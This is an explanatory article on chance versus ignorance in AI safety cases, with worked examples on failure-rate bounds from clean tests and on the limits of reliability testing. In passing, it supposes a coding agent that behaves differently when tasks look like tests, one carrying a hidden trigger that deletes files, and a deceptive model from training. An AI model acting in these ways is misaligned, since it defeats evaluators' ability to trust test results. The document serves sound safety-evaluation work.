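# Chance and ignorance in AI safety cases, capability tests and risk estimates

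## Two kinds of doubt behind a claim that an AI system rarely misbehaves

Developers of artificial intelligence often claim that a system will rarely do something harmful. The claim may rest on tests, on knowledge of how the system works or on expert judgment, and it usually carries a probability, stated or implied. That probability can reflect two kinds of doubt. Someone who knows exactly how often a system fails may still be unable to tell whether the next use will be a failure. Risk analysts call this kind of doubt *aleatory uncertainty*, or chance. The other kind, *epistemic uncertainty*, or ignorance, comes from missing knowledge, such as not knowing how often the system fails. Testing and study can reduce ignorance, but reducing chance usually means changing the system or the way people use it.

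### How language models produce answers, and how developers assess them

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and coding agents, writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. A model therefore defines a probability distribution over complete answers to a given prompt, as *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) sets out, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on another.

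In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open models, without using tricks to get around the models' safety training. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per request, always taking the most probable next token, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74% of them. For many requests, the probability of a harmful answer was small but above zero, so a single answer was unlikely to reveal it.

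Such small probabilities matter at scale. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in public use process billions a day.

Claims that misbehavior is rare often appear inside a *safety case*, which Buhl, Sett and colleagues define in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A safety case consists of objectives, an argument that the system meets them, evidence for the argument and the conditions under which it holds. In an illustrative sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the objective is to keep the probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The sketch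 uses an argument from inability, which is that the system could not cause such harm even if it tried. The use of safety cases for AI is still recent, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) proposes new foundations for it, drawn from established practice in safety assurance.

An argument from inability needs evidence about what the system can do. Developers get much of this evidence from *dangerous-capability evaluations*, which test whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack or helping to make a biological weapon. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) judges that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability, and that the worst behavior testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst the model could do.

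A *risk estimate* puts a number on the harm itself. A common engineering definition of risk, given in TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, is the probability of an undesired event multiplied by its consequences. Capability tests alone do not provide that number. Showing that a model can write a working cyberattack gives little information about how often people will use it for one or how much harm would result. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the step from capability results to broader risk models among the field's unsolved problems.

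### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose someone wants to predict how a bent coin will land, and ten tosses give six heads. The coin's long-run rate of heads might then plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.85. After 1,000 tosses with 600 heads, the plausible range shrinks to roughly 0.57 to 0.63. But anyone who bets on heads will still lose about two bets in five, even after seeing a million tosses.

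*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) uses a similar example of a coin. Someone who has tossed it a thousand times can estimate the odds of the next toss better than a newcomer can, but the toss is just as random. Learning also slows as tosses accumulate, because the error in the estimated rate shrinks with the square root of their number. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that going from 10 tosses to 1,000 cuts the error tenfold, while the next 1,000 tosses cut it by a factor of only 1.41.

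Chance, or aleatory uncertainty, is the doubt about a single outcome that remains even when the rate is known exactly, given the chosen description of the system. Ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty, is doubt that comes from not knowing something, such as the rate or which account of the system is true, and that learning more could reduce. The chosen description matters because someone who knew the full physics of a coin toss could predict it better than chance. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) concludes from this that the line between the two is clear only within a particular model of the situation, though people still dispute this.

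Inspecting a coin can sometimes reduce ignorance about it faster than tossing it again. The University of Dundee's *Example: coin toss* includes the possibility that the coin has the same face on both sides, which a look at each side would settle at once. There may also be no single rate to find, because a skilled person can influence how a coin lands. Cook, a mathematician writing about a warped coin, treats this as a further level of uncertainty, about the model of the coin as well as the rate within that model.

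The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) illustrates both kinds of doubt with a detector that sometimes gives false alarms. Engineers may have a good estimate of how often this happens, but whether a false alarm will occur on a particular day is still random. If the detection technology is new, they may also not know the rate, which experiments can help them estimate.

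### A failure rate, and a belief about the failure rate

An AI system's *failure rate*, p, corresponds to the coin's rate of heads. It is the probability that one run of the system, drawn from stated conditions of use, produces the harmful behavior. The failure rate describes chance, and doubt about its value is ignorance. Expressing that doubt requires a separate probability distribution over the values p might have.

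Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, gave this two-level picture a form that risk analysts could use. They worked on nuclear power risks when critics were attacking a large American study of reactor accidents, partly for the uncertainty of its results. Whenever an analyst presented a curve showing the likelihood of accidents of different sizes, someone would ask how confident the analyst was in the curve. Kaplan and Garrick thought there was a valid idea behind this question, even though it seemed to have no meaning if the curve already expressed the analyst's confidence.

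They used *frequency* for the result of repeated trials, real or imagined, and *probability* for a degree of belief. To give belief a scale, they imagined a basket of coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000. Saying that a horse will win with probability 0.632 means being as confident of the win as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower. This distinction makes it possible to answer the awkward question. If the proposed course of action were taken a great many times, a definite fraction of the trials would end badly. Nobody has run those trials, so the analyst draws a probability curve over the possible values of that fraction.

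In the terms used here, the failure rate p is Kaplan and Garrick's frequency, and the curve over it, f(p), is their probability. A person who wants a single figure for the next run can get one by averaging the possible failure rates, each weighted by how strongly the analyst believes in it:

P(harm on the next run) = ∫ p f(p) dp, with p running from 0 to 1.

The curve cannot be recovered from its average, because very different curves can have the same average. This is one reason Kaplan and Garrick held that a single number is too small a concept to communicate risk. With the whole curve, an analyst can give both a limit on the failure rate and their confidence in that limit, such as "we are 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than one in ten thousand." Buhl and colleagues leave room for this in their sketch by asking the developer to explain how confident it is that the system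 meets the one-in-ten-million objective.

Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, shows what such a curve looks like when all the evidence is favorable. A laboratory gives a hundred mice a low dose of a substance, and none gets sick. The analyst can be confident that the true illness rate is not high. But a hundred mice are too few to distinguish one very low rate from another, so without other evidence the curve stays broad at the low end. Kaplan would use the whole curve in making the decision.

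The curve also depends on what the person drawing it knows. Kaplan and Garrick recall a man in Los Angeles who didn't know that someone had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said it was perfectly safe to reach in, but the people who knew about the snake would have disagreed. Likewise, a developer who has read every test log and a regulator who has read only the summary can draw different curves for the same AI system without either reasoning badly.

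### Two meanings of "a 1% chance of harm"

Suppose an analyst says that an AI system has a 1% chance of doing harm the next time it runs. She may know from long experience that p, the share of runs that do harm, is 0.01. Or she may be 99% sure that the system never does harm (p = 0) and 1% sure that it always does (p = 1), perhaps because of a suspected design flaw that nobody has checked. The average value of p is 0.01 in both cases, so she should give the same odds of harm on a single run.

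The two kinds of doubt can give the same probability for a single run but different probabilities for the outcomes of two runs. A reader's comment on *Two Types of (Human) Uncertainty*, an online essay about how the two states of mind feel, illustrates this with coins. Two tosses of a fair coin can give heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads or tails-tails, each with probability 25%. If the coin always lands the same way and nobody knows which, only heads-heads and tails-tails are possible, at 50% each. The table applies the same reasoning to the analyst's 1%.

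| | Known failure rate of 1% | 1% belief that the system always does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm on the next run | 1% | 1% |
| Expected number of harmful runs in 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of at least one harmful run in 100 | about 63% | 1% |
| Probability that all 100 runs do harm | practically zero | 1% |
| Probability of harm on the second run, if the first was harmless | 1% | 0% |

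The last row matters most for testing. An analyst who already knows the rate of harm learns nothing from a harmless run, but if she was worried that the system always does harm, one harmless run rules that out. The other rows matter to anyone who bears the consequences. A company facing a known rate can plan for a steady trickle of incidents and decide whether it can tolerate them. If the 1% is instead a belief about a flaw, the company will probably see no incidents, but there is a small chance that every run will go wrong.

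Real claims seldom fall at either extreme. An analyst may think that a system most likely fails once in a million runs, but give some weight to a rate of once in ten thousand and a little to a flaw that nobody has found. A single percentage can hide how the analyst weighed these possibilities.

### A coding agent with a clean test record

Suppose a developer builds a coding agent, a language model that writes software, runs commands and edits files with little supervision. The developer tests it on 30,000 separate programming tasks, and the testers observe no harmful acts, such as deleting a customer's data without permission or sending passwords to an outsider. The developer now wants to release the agent and expects customers to run it 10 million times a month.

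SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade publication, reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs of its internal coding agents over five months. No real run triggered the monitor's highest severity level. About 1,000 triggered a moderate alert, many of them because staff were trying to provoke bad behavior.

Each of the 30,000 runs is a *clean test*, meaning that nobody observed the harmful behavior during it. The behavior may still have occurred, since a monitor can miss things. A single month of use will also contain more than 300 times as many runs as the whole test program.

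Whoever decides on the release will first want to know how high the failure rate could be, given the clean record, and how confident anyone can be in that limit. If the agent does harm once in a million runs and customers run it ten million times a month, they should expect about ten harmful acts a month, though the actual number will vary by chance. The decision then depends on how bad each act would be and whether anyone could stop it in time.

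The decision-maker should also ask whether the agent's failure rate, p, is the same in the tests and after release. Customers may set tasks that the testers never thought of, and the agent may behave differently when a task looks like a test. In either case, p differs between the tests and the release, and the 30,000 clean runs are direct evidence only about p in the tests.

It also matters whether failures would come singly or together. Suppose an agent is harmless except when it meets a certain version of a common software library, when it always deletes the wrong files. If no test included that version, the tests would show no failures. The agent could also run safely for months after release, until the library's makers publish that version and thousands of customers install it in the same week. An agent that fails at random once in a million runs would very probably have produced the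 same test record, but the company would need a different plan for it.

According to the National Academies, how a decision-maker should handle the remaining doubt depends on whether it comes from ignorance or chance. If the decision is hard because of something the analysts do not know, it can be worth investigating first, when time and money allow, though the findings may widen the uncertainty by exposing a problem that no one had considered. If the difficulty is chance, the main remedy is more reliable or independent equipment. For the coding agent, the choice is between paying for another 30,000 tests, examining the system in some other way, and stopping the tests to spend the money on a safer agent.

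## Where chance enters an AI system, and whether the line between chance and ignorance is real

When we give the coding agent a failure rate, we treat each run as a random draw, like a toss of the bent coin. Runs differ for several reasons, only some of which are inside the model. Much of the dispute over the line between chance and ignorance is about who could predict this variation, which depends on where it comes from.

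### Chance in the choice of tokens

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example of how a customer-support agent picks its next token. The model scores each option: 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a question and −1.0 for denying the request. The softmax function raises *e* to each score and divides each result by the total, giving probabilities of about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. The software then draws a number between 0 and 1 and matches it to an option. If denying the request is the harmful act, the agent does harm whenever the number is above about 0.98.

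Outside games, people rarely know probabilities this well. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* finds clear-cut cases only in textbook devices, such as dice and coins that everyone assumes are fair. Token sampling comes close to a real case, because the software computes the probabilities it samples from. The developer can change them with a setting called temperature, which divides every score before the softmax step. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of a denial falls to 0.1%, and at 2 it rises to about 8%.

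Even so, a developer who knows the odds for each token can compute the chance of any particular answer without knowing the total chance of a harmful one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible continuations just 20 tokens long, far too many to sort into harmful and harmless.

A model's answers often vary even at temperature zero, a setting that should remove this source of chance by making the software always take the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines Lab, reports a test in which a large open model was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City."

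The answers varied because the server was also handling other people's requests. It processes requests in batches, whose size depends on how busy it is. Batch size can change the order in which the chip adds numbers, and because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different sum. When the engineers made the calculation independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The server had been deterministic in the sense that the same requests from all its users would have produced the same answers again, but it seemed random to a single user, who could not see the other requests. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats such effects as shifts in the token probabilities, so they may also matter when the temperature is above zero.

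### Chance from outside the model

Much of the variation in an agent's behavior comes from the conditions it runs in. Customers set different tasks, databases change between runs, and a tool may time out. Hydari and Iqbal point out that no setting in the sampling software can keep a webpage from changing.

This is why a model with no random sampling at all can still fail "at random." Let x stand for the whole situation that the agent faces in a run: the task, the files and the responses that its tools would give. Let q(x) be the probability that it does harm in that situation. The failure rate averages q(x) over the situations that arise in use, weighted by how often each one arises:

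p = Σ P(x) q(x).

For a fully deterministic agent, q(x) is either 0 or 1. The failure rate p can still be one in a million if one run in a million presents a situation in which the agent always does harm. The Llama model described earlier is a real example. Even without random sampling, it answered about five of the 313 harmful requests harmfully. It should give the same harmful answers every time under the same serving conditions, but someone who picked a request blindly would have a small chance of getting one.

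Training also introduces chance, but only before release. Developers typically start from random numbers and shuffle the training data, so repeating the process could produce a model that behaves differently. Customers use only the model that the developer released. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith and colleagues, 2025) accounts for the randomness in training by treating the random seed, the number from which software generates its "random" choices, as another input to a deterministic learning method.

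Finally, the damage an act does depends on events in the world. A deleted file may have a backup, or a colleague may notice in time. These events affect the risk but not p, because a deletion counts towards p whether or not anyone recovers the file.

### The argument that the line is not in nature

In almost all of these cases, someone with more information could have predicted what looked like chance. The user could not have foreseen which Feynman answer would appear, but an engineer with a record of every request on the server could have. Skeptics about the distinction generalize from cases like this, and their argument has four steps:

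1. An outcome counts as random only under some description of the system, which leaves more than one outcome possible.
2. For almost any such outcome, a fuller description exists that would predict it better.
3. Anyone who lacks the fuller description is therefore missing knowledge, and missing knowledge is ignorance.
4. The system itself does not favor one description over the other. The analyst chooses.

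If all four hold, "chance" mostly describes the analyst's choice of model rather than the system. Gansch and Adee's *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, a paper on self-driving cars, illustrates this with a universe of two planets. Newton's laws predict exactly where each planet will be. An observer could instead record positions for a long time and work out how often a planet appears in each region of space. Under this second model, a planet's position at any instant is a matter of chance, although the planets are the same. Both models are accurate and useful.

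The second premise has a known exception in quantum physics, where on many interpretations no fuller description exists. This exception hardly matters for software. In *Robustness of RISMC Insights under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications*, a study for the US nuclear program, Unwin, Eslinger and Johnson (2012) hold that outside the quantum domain, uncertainty is called irreducible more for practical reasons than on principle. Similarly, in machine learning, according to *JUCAL* (2026), collecting more examples of the same kind does not reduce aleatory uncertainty, but measuring additional features of each example can.

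Many engineers reject the conclusion. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) hold in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* that chance is a property of the structure and ignorance a property of the person analyzing it. In their example, a structure has a mean resistance of 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and the load on it has a mean of 20 with a standard deviation of 4. The probability that the load exceeds the resistance, causing the structure to fail, is about 0.27%. On their account, if the means and standard deviations are right, no amount of data would change that figure.

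But suppose an engineer measures one particular structure and finds its resistance is 25. Its probability of failure is now about 11%, with only the load left to chance, while 0.27% is still correct for structures of that type. The engineer moved the line between chance and ignorance by asking about a single structure, as the skeptics say. That doesn't make the line arbitrary, because Li and colleagues are right that once someone has chosen the question, the remaining variation is a fact that the analyst can get wrong.

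Specialists can disagree about whether a sensor's noise is chance or ignorance. In an email exchange published as Kaizer (2020), *Defining Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Joshua Kaizer of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission held that a given sensor's noise is chance, because only replacing the sensor can lower it. Scott Ferson, a risk analyst, called it ignorance, because averaging repeated readings tells you more about the quantity being measured. He then granted that the answer depends on which set of measurements is meant, and compared separating the two kinds of uncertainty to dividing ice from snow.

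### What the choice of label changes

In the best-known answer to the puzzle, the structural engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009, *Aleatory or epistemic? Does it matter?*) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeler sees a way to reduce it, by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeler sees none. The choice between the labels is pragmatic, and its main use is to show which uncertainties someone could reduce.

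Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen also warn that the choice between calling an uncertainty chance or ignorance has consequences, because ignorance can make separate events statistically dependent. The analyst who was 1% sure that a system always does harm would miss this dependence if she treated her doubt as chance and the runs as independent. They show the same effect in systems of several components and in structures whose reliability changes over time.

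Unwin and colleagues tested the distinction between chance and ignorance on a model of welds that crack under corrosion and stress. The model is deterministic, but its inputs are uncertain. The researchers ran it in two nested loops, varying the inputs they labeled as chance in the inner loop and those they labeled as ignorance in the outer one. Then they changed some of the labels. The labels make no difference if every result is pooled into one distribution. But if an analyst averages over the inner loop, the variation in an input placed there is averaged out, while the same input in the outer loop adds uncertainty about the average. They concluded that the insights decision-makers draw from such a study are unlikely in general to hold when inputs are relabeled. They analyzed only one component, but the mechanism behind the result is general.

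Separating chance from ignorance can also take a lot of work. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty* reviews a method for estimating earthquake hazards that requires analysts to treat the two separately, and judges that much if not most of the effort in such a study would go into handling uncertainty.

### Two labels for too many quantities

Machine-learning researchers adopted the distinction between chance and ignorance as their systems moved into practical uses with safety requirements (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, 2019). They needed formulas to compute the two kinds of uncertainty, but the formulas gave conflicting results.

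*Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a 2025 blog post from the machine-learning conference ICLR, gives an example close to the analyst's suspected flaw. A program has narrowed its beliefs to two possibilities, that an event never happens or that it always happens. Some researchers measure ignorance by how much the remaining possibilities disagree, which makes the program's ignorance as large as it can be. Others count how many possibilities remain, and because only two do, they would put its ignorance close to zero. A developer who reported "low epistemic uncertainty" about an agent in this state could be using a respectable definition and still badly mislead the reader.

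Definitions of chance also conflict. If a researcher fits a straight line to a curved relationship, some error will remain no matter how much data they collect. One school calls this error aleatory because more data cannot remove it, and another calls it epistemic because a better choice of model would. The post also cites experiments with twelve methods that each estimate the two kinds of uncertainty separately. The rank correlations between the two estimates were 0.8 to 0.999, so in practice the methods were largely measuring the same thing twice. The post recommends keeping both words, provided that people define them and say what they want the estimate for.

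Bickford Smith and colleagues object more fundamentally that two labels are too few for the four things researchers want to discuss: how unsure a model is, how far more data would help, how well the model performs and how widely the data vary. As a result, each label has picked up several meanings. They would instead start from a decision and measure uncertainty as the loss the decision-maker expects even after choosing the best available action. The reducible part is the amount by which new data should lower that loss.

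Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its agent has a dangerous hidden flaw. Releasing a flawed agent would mean a loss of 100, holding back a sound one a loss of 10, and the other two outcomes no loss. The expected loss is 20 for release and 8 for holding back, so the developer should hold back. Its uncertainty, measured as the expected loss of the better option, is 8. An inspection certain to show whether the agent has the flaw would bring the expected loss to zero, so all of the uncertainty would be reducible. More tests that could never expose the flaw would leave the expected loss at 8, so none of it would be reducible. The developer starts out equally unsure about the flaw in both cases, so how much of the uncertainty is reducible depends on what evidence it plans to gather.

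Bickford Smith and colleagues conclude that whether uncertainty can be reduced depends on the loss, the learning method and the data-gathering policy. They recommend dropping the two-way distinction between chance and ignorance in machine learning. That would go too far for claims about rare misbehavior, because the simpler distinction between a failure rate and a belief about that rate still holds despite their criticism. Using this distinction requires specifying which runs the rate covers and what evidence could change the belief.

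### Three hard cases

In the example of the agent that might have a hidden trigger, a library version that makes it delete the wrong files, the developer's doubt about whether the trigger exists is ignorance. If it does exist, the developer is also unsure when customers will meet it, and that is chance under the description "a task drawn from ordinary use". Finding the trigger would change this too, because the developer could then block that library version and bring this part of the failure rate to zero, making failures that had looked like bad luck from outside avoidable.

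A disposition fixed once, during training, is more like a coin that has landed but is still covered. If a training recipe produces a deceptive model one time in 20, the developer faces a 5% chance before training. Afterward, the model is either deceptive or not, and the 5% is now a degree of belief about that model and all its copies, which share its disposition. The developer could learn more about the recipe by training another hundred models, but someone would have to study this model to find out whether it is deceptive.

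The third case is a random seed that the developer could record but does not. Hydari and Iqbal show that each step an agent takes is deterministic once the seed, model, input, sampling method and computing environment are fixed. In principle, the developer could therefore predict every harmful act by running each step in advance with the same seed. This would roughly double the cost of running the model, and the prediction would fail wherever a tool returned something different the second time. For customers, who never see the seed, the outcome is in practice a matter of chance.

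The seed also matters after an accident. With the seed and the tool responses on file, an investigator may be able to replay the run and find out whether an unlikely token set off the failure. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes exact reproduction of a large model's output as a tractable engineering problem, so the obstacles are mostly cost and habit. Logging takes little effort, but it has to be set up before the run. Without those records, the investigator may never be able to resolve the doubt about the cause.

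### Failures missing from the analysis

*Completeness uncertainty* is doubt about whether the analysis has left out a way of failing, whereas in each of the cases above the analyst at least knew what to ask. Gansch and Adee call something very close to it ontological uncertainty, and explain it with their two planets. One day the planets move in a way that neither model allows, because there is a third planet that nobody had considered. More observations had made the estimated positions more precise, but within a model that was wrong. Gansch and Adee want the safety case for a self-driving car to show that its makers have addressed this possibility.

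Suppose the coding agent's testers checked for deleted data and leaked passwords, but did not think to check whether the agent copied a customer's private code into a public project. All 30,000 runs could pass their checks even if the agent copied private code in some of them. The developer's curve f(p) describes belief about the rate of the harms the testers checked for, under the conditions the analysis covers. The curve can be narrow and well supported yet carry no information about a harm they did not check for.

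One reply is to add a line for "anything else" and give it a probability. Many Bayesians would accept this, since they hold that probability distributions can model uncertainty of any origin. *The role of epistemic uncertainty in risk analysis* describes that position as part of a long controversy. But evidence for the number is hard to find. *Distinguishing and integrating aleatoric and epistemic variation in uncertainty quantification* (2011) counts the omission of important aspects of a system as a form of ignorance, and says there is little justification for modeling most kinds of ignorance with random variables. An allowance for the unknown, perhaps based on how often earlier analyses missed something important, may still be better than none. But it comes from outside the analysis, so readers should be able to see it separately from the figures that the tests support.

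### A working criterion

When deciding whether to release an agent, it helps to ask who could reduce each doubt, how, at what cost and by when. The *General introduction* to the uncertainty analysis software from CEA, the French atomic energy commission, shows why it matters who. The lifetime of a component is random for the company that buys it, but the manufacturer can pay for research to make that lifetime less variable. The table gives plausible answers for the coding agent.

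| Doubt | By whom, and by what means | At what cost, and by when |
|---|---|---|
| Which token the agent will pick next | The developer, by running the step in advance with the same seed | About one extra run for every run, each time |
| What tasks customers will set | The developer, through a trial with a few customers | Some weeks' delay, before full release |
| Whether a hidden trigger exists | The developer or an outside auditor, by examining the model and its training data | Hard to predict, and perhaps not before release |
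| Why a particular run failed | An investigator, by replaying the run | Little if the developer kept the records, otherwise perhaps impossible |
| Whether the list of harms is complete | Outside reviewers and customers, by reporting what the testers missed | Continues for as long as the agent is in use |

The decision-maker can use the answers to see where money and time could help. If nobody can determine before the release date whether a model has a hidden trigger, the developer may have to accept that uncertainty, much as it accepts the randomness of token sampling. But the uncertainty about the trigger is still ignorance, and the developer should not treat it as chance in its calculations.

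## What a run of clean tests shows about a failure rate

The coding agent's developer has 30,000 clean tests and wants to know how high the failure rate p could still be. The agent gets through one run without harm with probability 1 − p, and through n independent runs with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher the rate, the less likely a long clean record becomes. The developer can therefore look for the rate at which the record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

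(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If the failure rate were higher than 3/n, the chance of n clean runs in a row would be less than 5%, so 3/n is an upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence. For 30,000 clean runs, the bound is 1 in 10,000.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) traces the formal version of this bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the bound to control programs that learn by trial and error, and calculates that about 45 clean episodes are enough to show a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence.

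At 10 million runs a month, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean about 1,000 harmful acts a month. The true rate may be far lower, but the tests are poor evidence of that. An agent that does harm once in a million runs would pass all 30,000 tests about 97% of the time, and one that never does harm would always pass, so the clean record hardly helps to tell them apart.

The "95%" means that an agent with a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 would have had less than a 5% chance of producing this record. It does not mean that there is a 95% probability that this agent's rate is below 1 in 10,000. That probability also depends on what the developer believed before the tests. Someone who began by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely would end up about 95% sure that p is below 3/n, but other starting beliefs can lead to very different conclusions.

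The number of failure-free tests needed is inversely proportional to the target failure rate. For 99% confidence, it is 4.6 divided by that rate, compared with 3 divided by the rate for 95% confidence. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) set this out for industrial systems in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence | Harmful acts at that rate, with 10 million runs a month |
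|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 1,000 a month |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 100 a month |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 10 a month |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 46 million | 1 a month |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 460 million | 1 in ten months |

To show that customers should expect no more than one harmful act a month, the developer would need 30 million clean tests before release, the equivalent of three months of customer use.

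Some industries can meet their targets this way. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, describes the software that protects the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England. The software acts only when something goes wrong at the plant, so a modest target of one failure in 1,000 or 10,000 demands can be enough. Engineers tested it on about 46,000 demands.

Kaur examines the same limit in another way, by asking how far a clean record should shift someone's odds between two failure rates, one half the other. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. For failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean record on all of them shifts the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of almost 14. For 0.1% and 0.05% the factor is only 1.3, and for 0.001% and 0.0005% it is practically 1. On this basis, Kaur judges current benchmarks adequate for common harms but several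 orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Tests that safe and unsafe models pass at very different rates would need far fewer runs.

### What the bound assumes

The formula multiplies together n copies of the same probability, 1 − p. This is valid only if the runs are independent, the tests match the conditions of use, the judge catches every failure, and the system stays the same.

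Independence fails when tests resemble one another too closely. If the developer produced its 30,000 tasks by rewording 300 originals, and the agent treats all versions of a task alike, the developer has in effect run only 300 tests, and the bound is 1 in 100. Independence can also fail when an agent carries information from one task to the next. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) treats each call to a language model as an independent trial and extrapolates to sustained use. But *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) excludes agents whose tasks depend on one another through memory or tools, because they violate this assumption.

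Even slight doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly reduce the confidence that a clean record supports. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model in which one failure can make the next more likely. At the extreme, every test has the same outcome as the first, so a system with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 99.99% chance of passing all its tests, however many there are. Salako and Zhao considered an assessor who gives a 5% probability to some positive correlation between tests. They calculated the lowest confidence in a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 that was compatible with the assessor's stated beliefs. As clean tests accumulated, this confidence rose and then fell toward zero. A very long clean record can be a sign that the tests are too easy or that the judge is missing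 failures.

The bound also applies only to the conditions that the testers sampled. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the inputs in use must have exactly the same distribution as those in the records. They describe software that stops doing its normal job and enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. If a new customer's equipment occasionally produces that combination, the software will fail there even though it has no failures on record.

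If the judge misses some failures, the upper bound on the failure rate rises. For example, a monitor that catches a random half of harmful acts effectively halves the number of tests, so the coding agent's bound becomes 1 in 5,000, or 2,000 harmful acts a month. If the monitor always misses one kind of harm, the clean record gives no bound on the rate of that kind.

Finally, the bound applies to the version that the developer tested. Littlewood recommends treating a repaired program as a new one and counting only the clean runs since the repair, because a bad repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removed. If the developer changes the agent's instructions after test 29,000, only the 1,000 tests after the change count, and the bound is about 1 in 300.

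Restarting the count can still require too few tests if the repair achieved nothing. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite a calculation for an assessor who begins with all failure rates equally likely and wants to be 99% sure that a program will handle its next 46 demands. The assessor needs 4,602 clean tests. If one test fails and the assessor assumes the repair changed nothing, the total rises to 9,229.

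### Butler and Finelli's argument

In 1993, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli applied this kind of arithmetic to software that lives depend on, such as aircraft flight controls. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, they considered a system whose probability of failure during a 10-hour mission must be at most one in a billion (10^-9). They calculated that testers would wait about 10 billion hours, on average, to see a single failure in a system that only just met this target.

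| Units on test at once | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Such systems were so expensive that testers could rarely afford more than ten. A single failure would also give only a crude estimate of the failure rate, so a proper estimate would take even longer.

Engineers had hoped to avoid the wait with *reliability-growth models*. Testers run a program until it fails, repair the fault and start again. They then fit a curve to the improvement and extrapolate it to the final version. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one of them, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to under 0.1% after the sixth. They fitted a line to the logarithms of these figures and extended it to the target, which for a system taking ten inputs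 a second is about 3 failures in 10^15 inputs. The program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but the 23rd fault would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing. Across the six programs, the time to find the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even if the fitted line held as far as the target.

Littlewood explains that this approach yields diminishing returns because testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so each later repair takes longer to reach and improves the program less. In data from one command-and-control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Records from large IBM systems suggest that about a third of their faults would each show up only once in about 5,000 years of use. Littlewood considers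 the last repair a more serious problem for safety-critical systems, because the trend before it cannot rule out that it added a new fault.

Butler and Finelli do allow an exception. The expected test time is

test time ≈ R × K × t / P,

where R is the time it takes to test one input, K the number of inputs per hour in use, t the length of the mission and P the acceptable probability of failure. A system that handles few inputs in use and can process test inputs quickly needs much less time. With tests of a tenth of a second each, a system that takes ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years. One that takes an input an hour needs about 32 years, one that takes an input a day 1.3 years, and one that takes an input a month 16 days.

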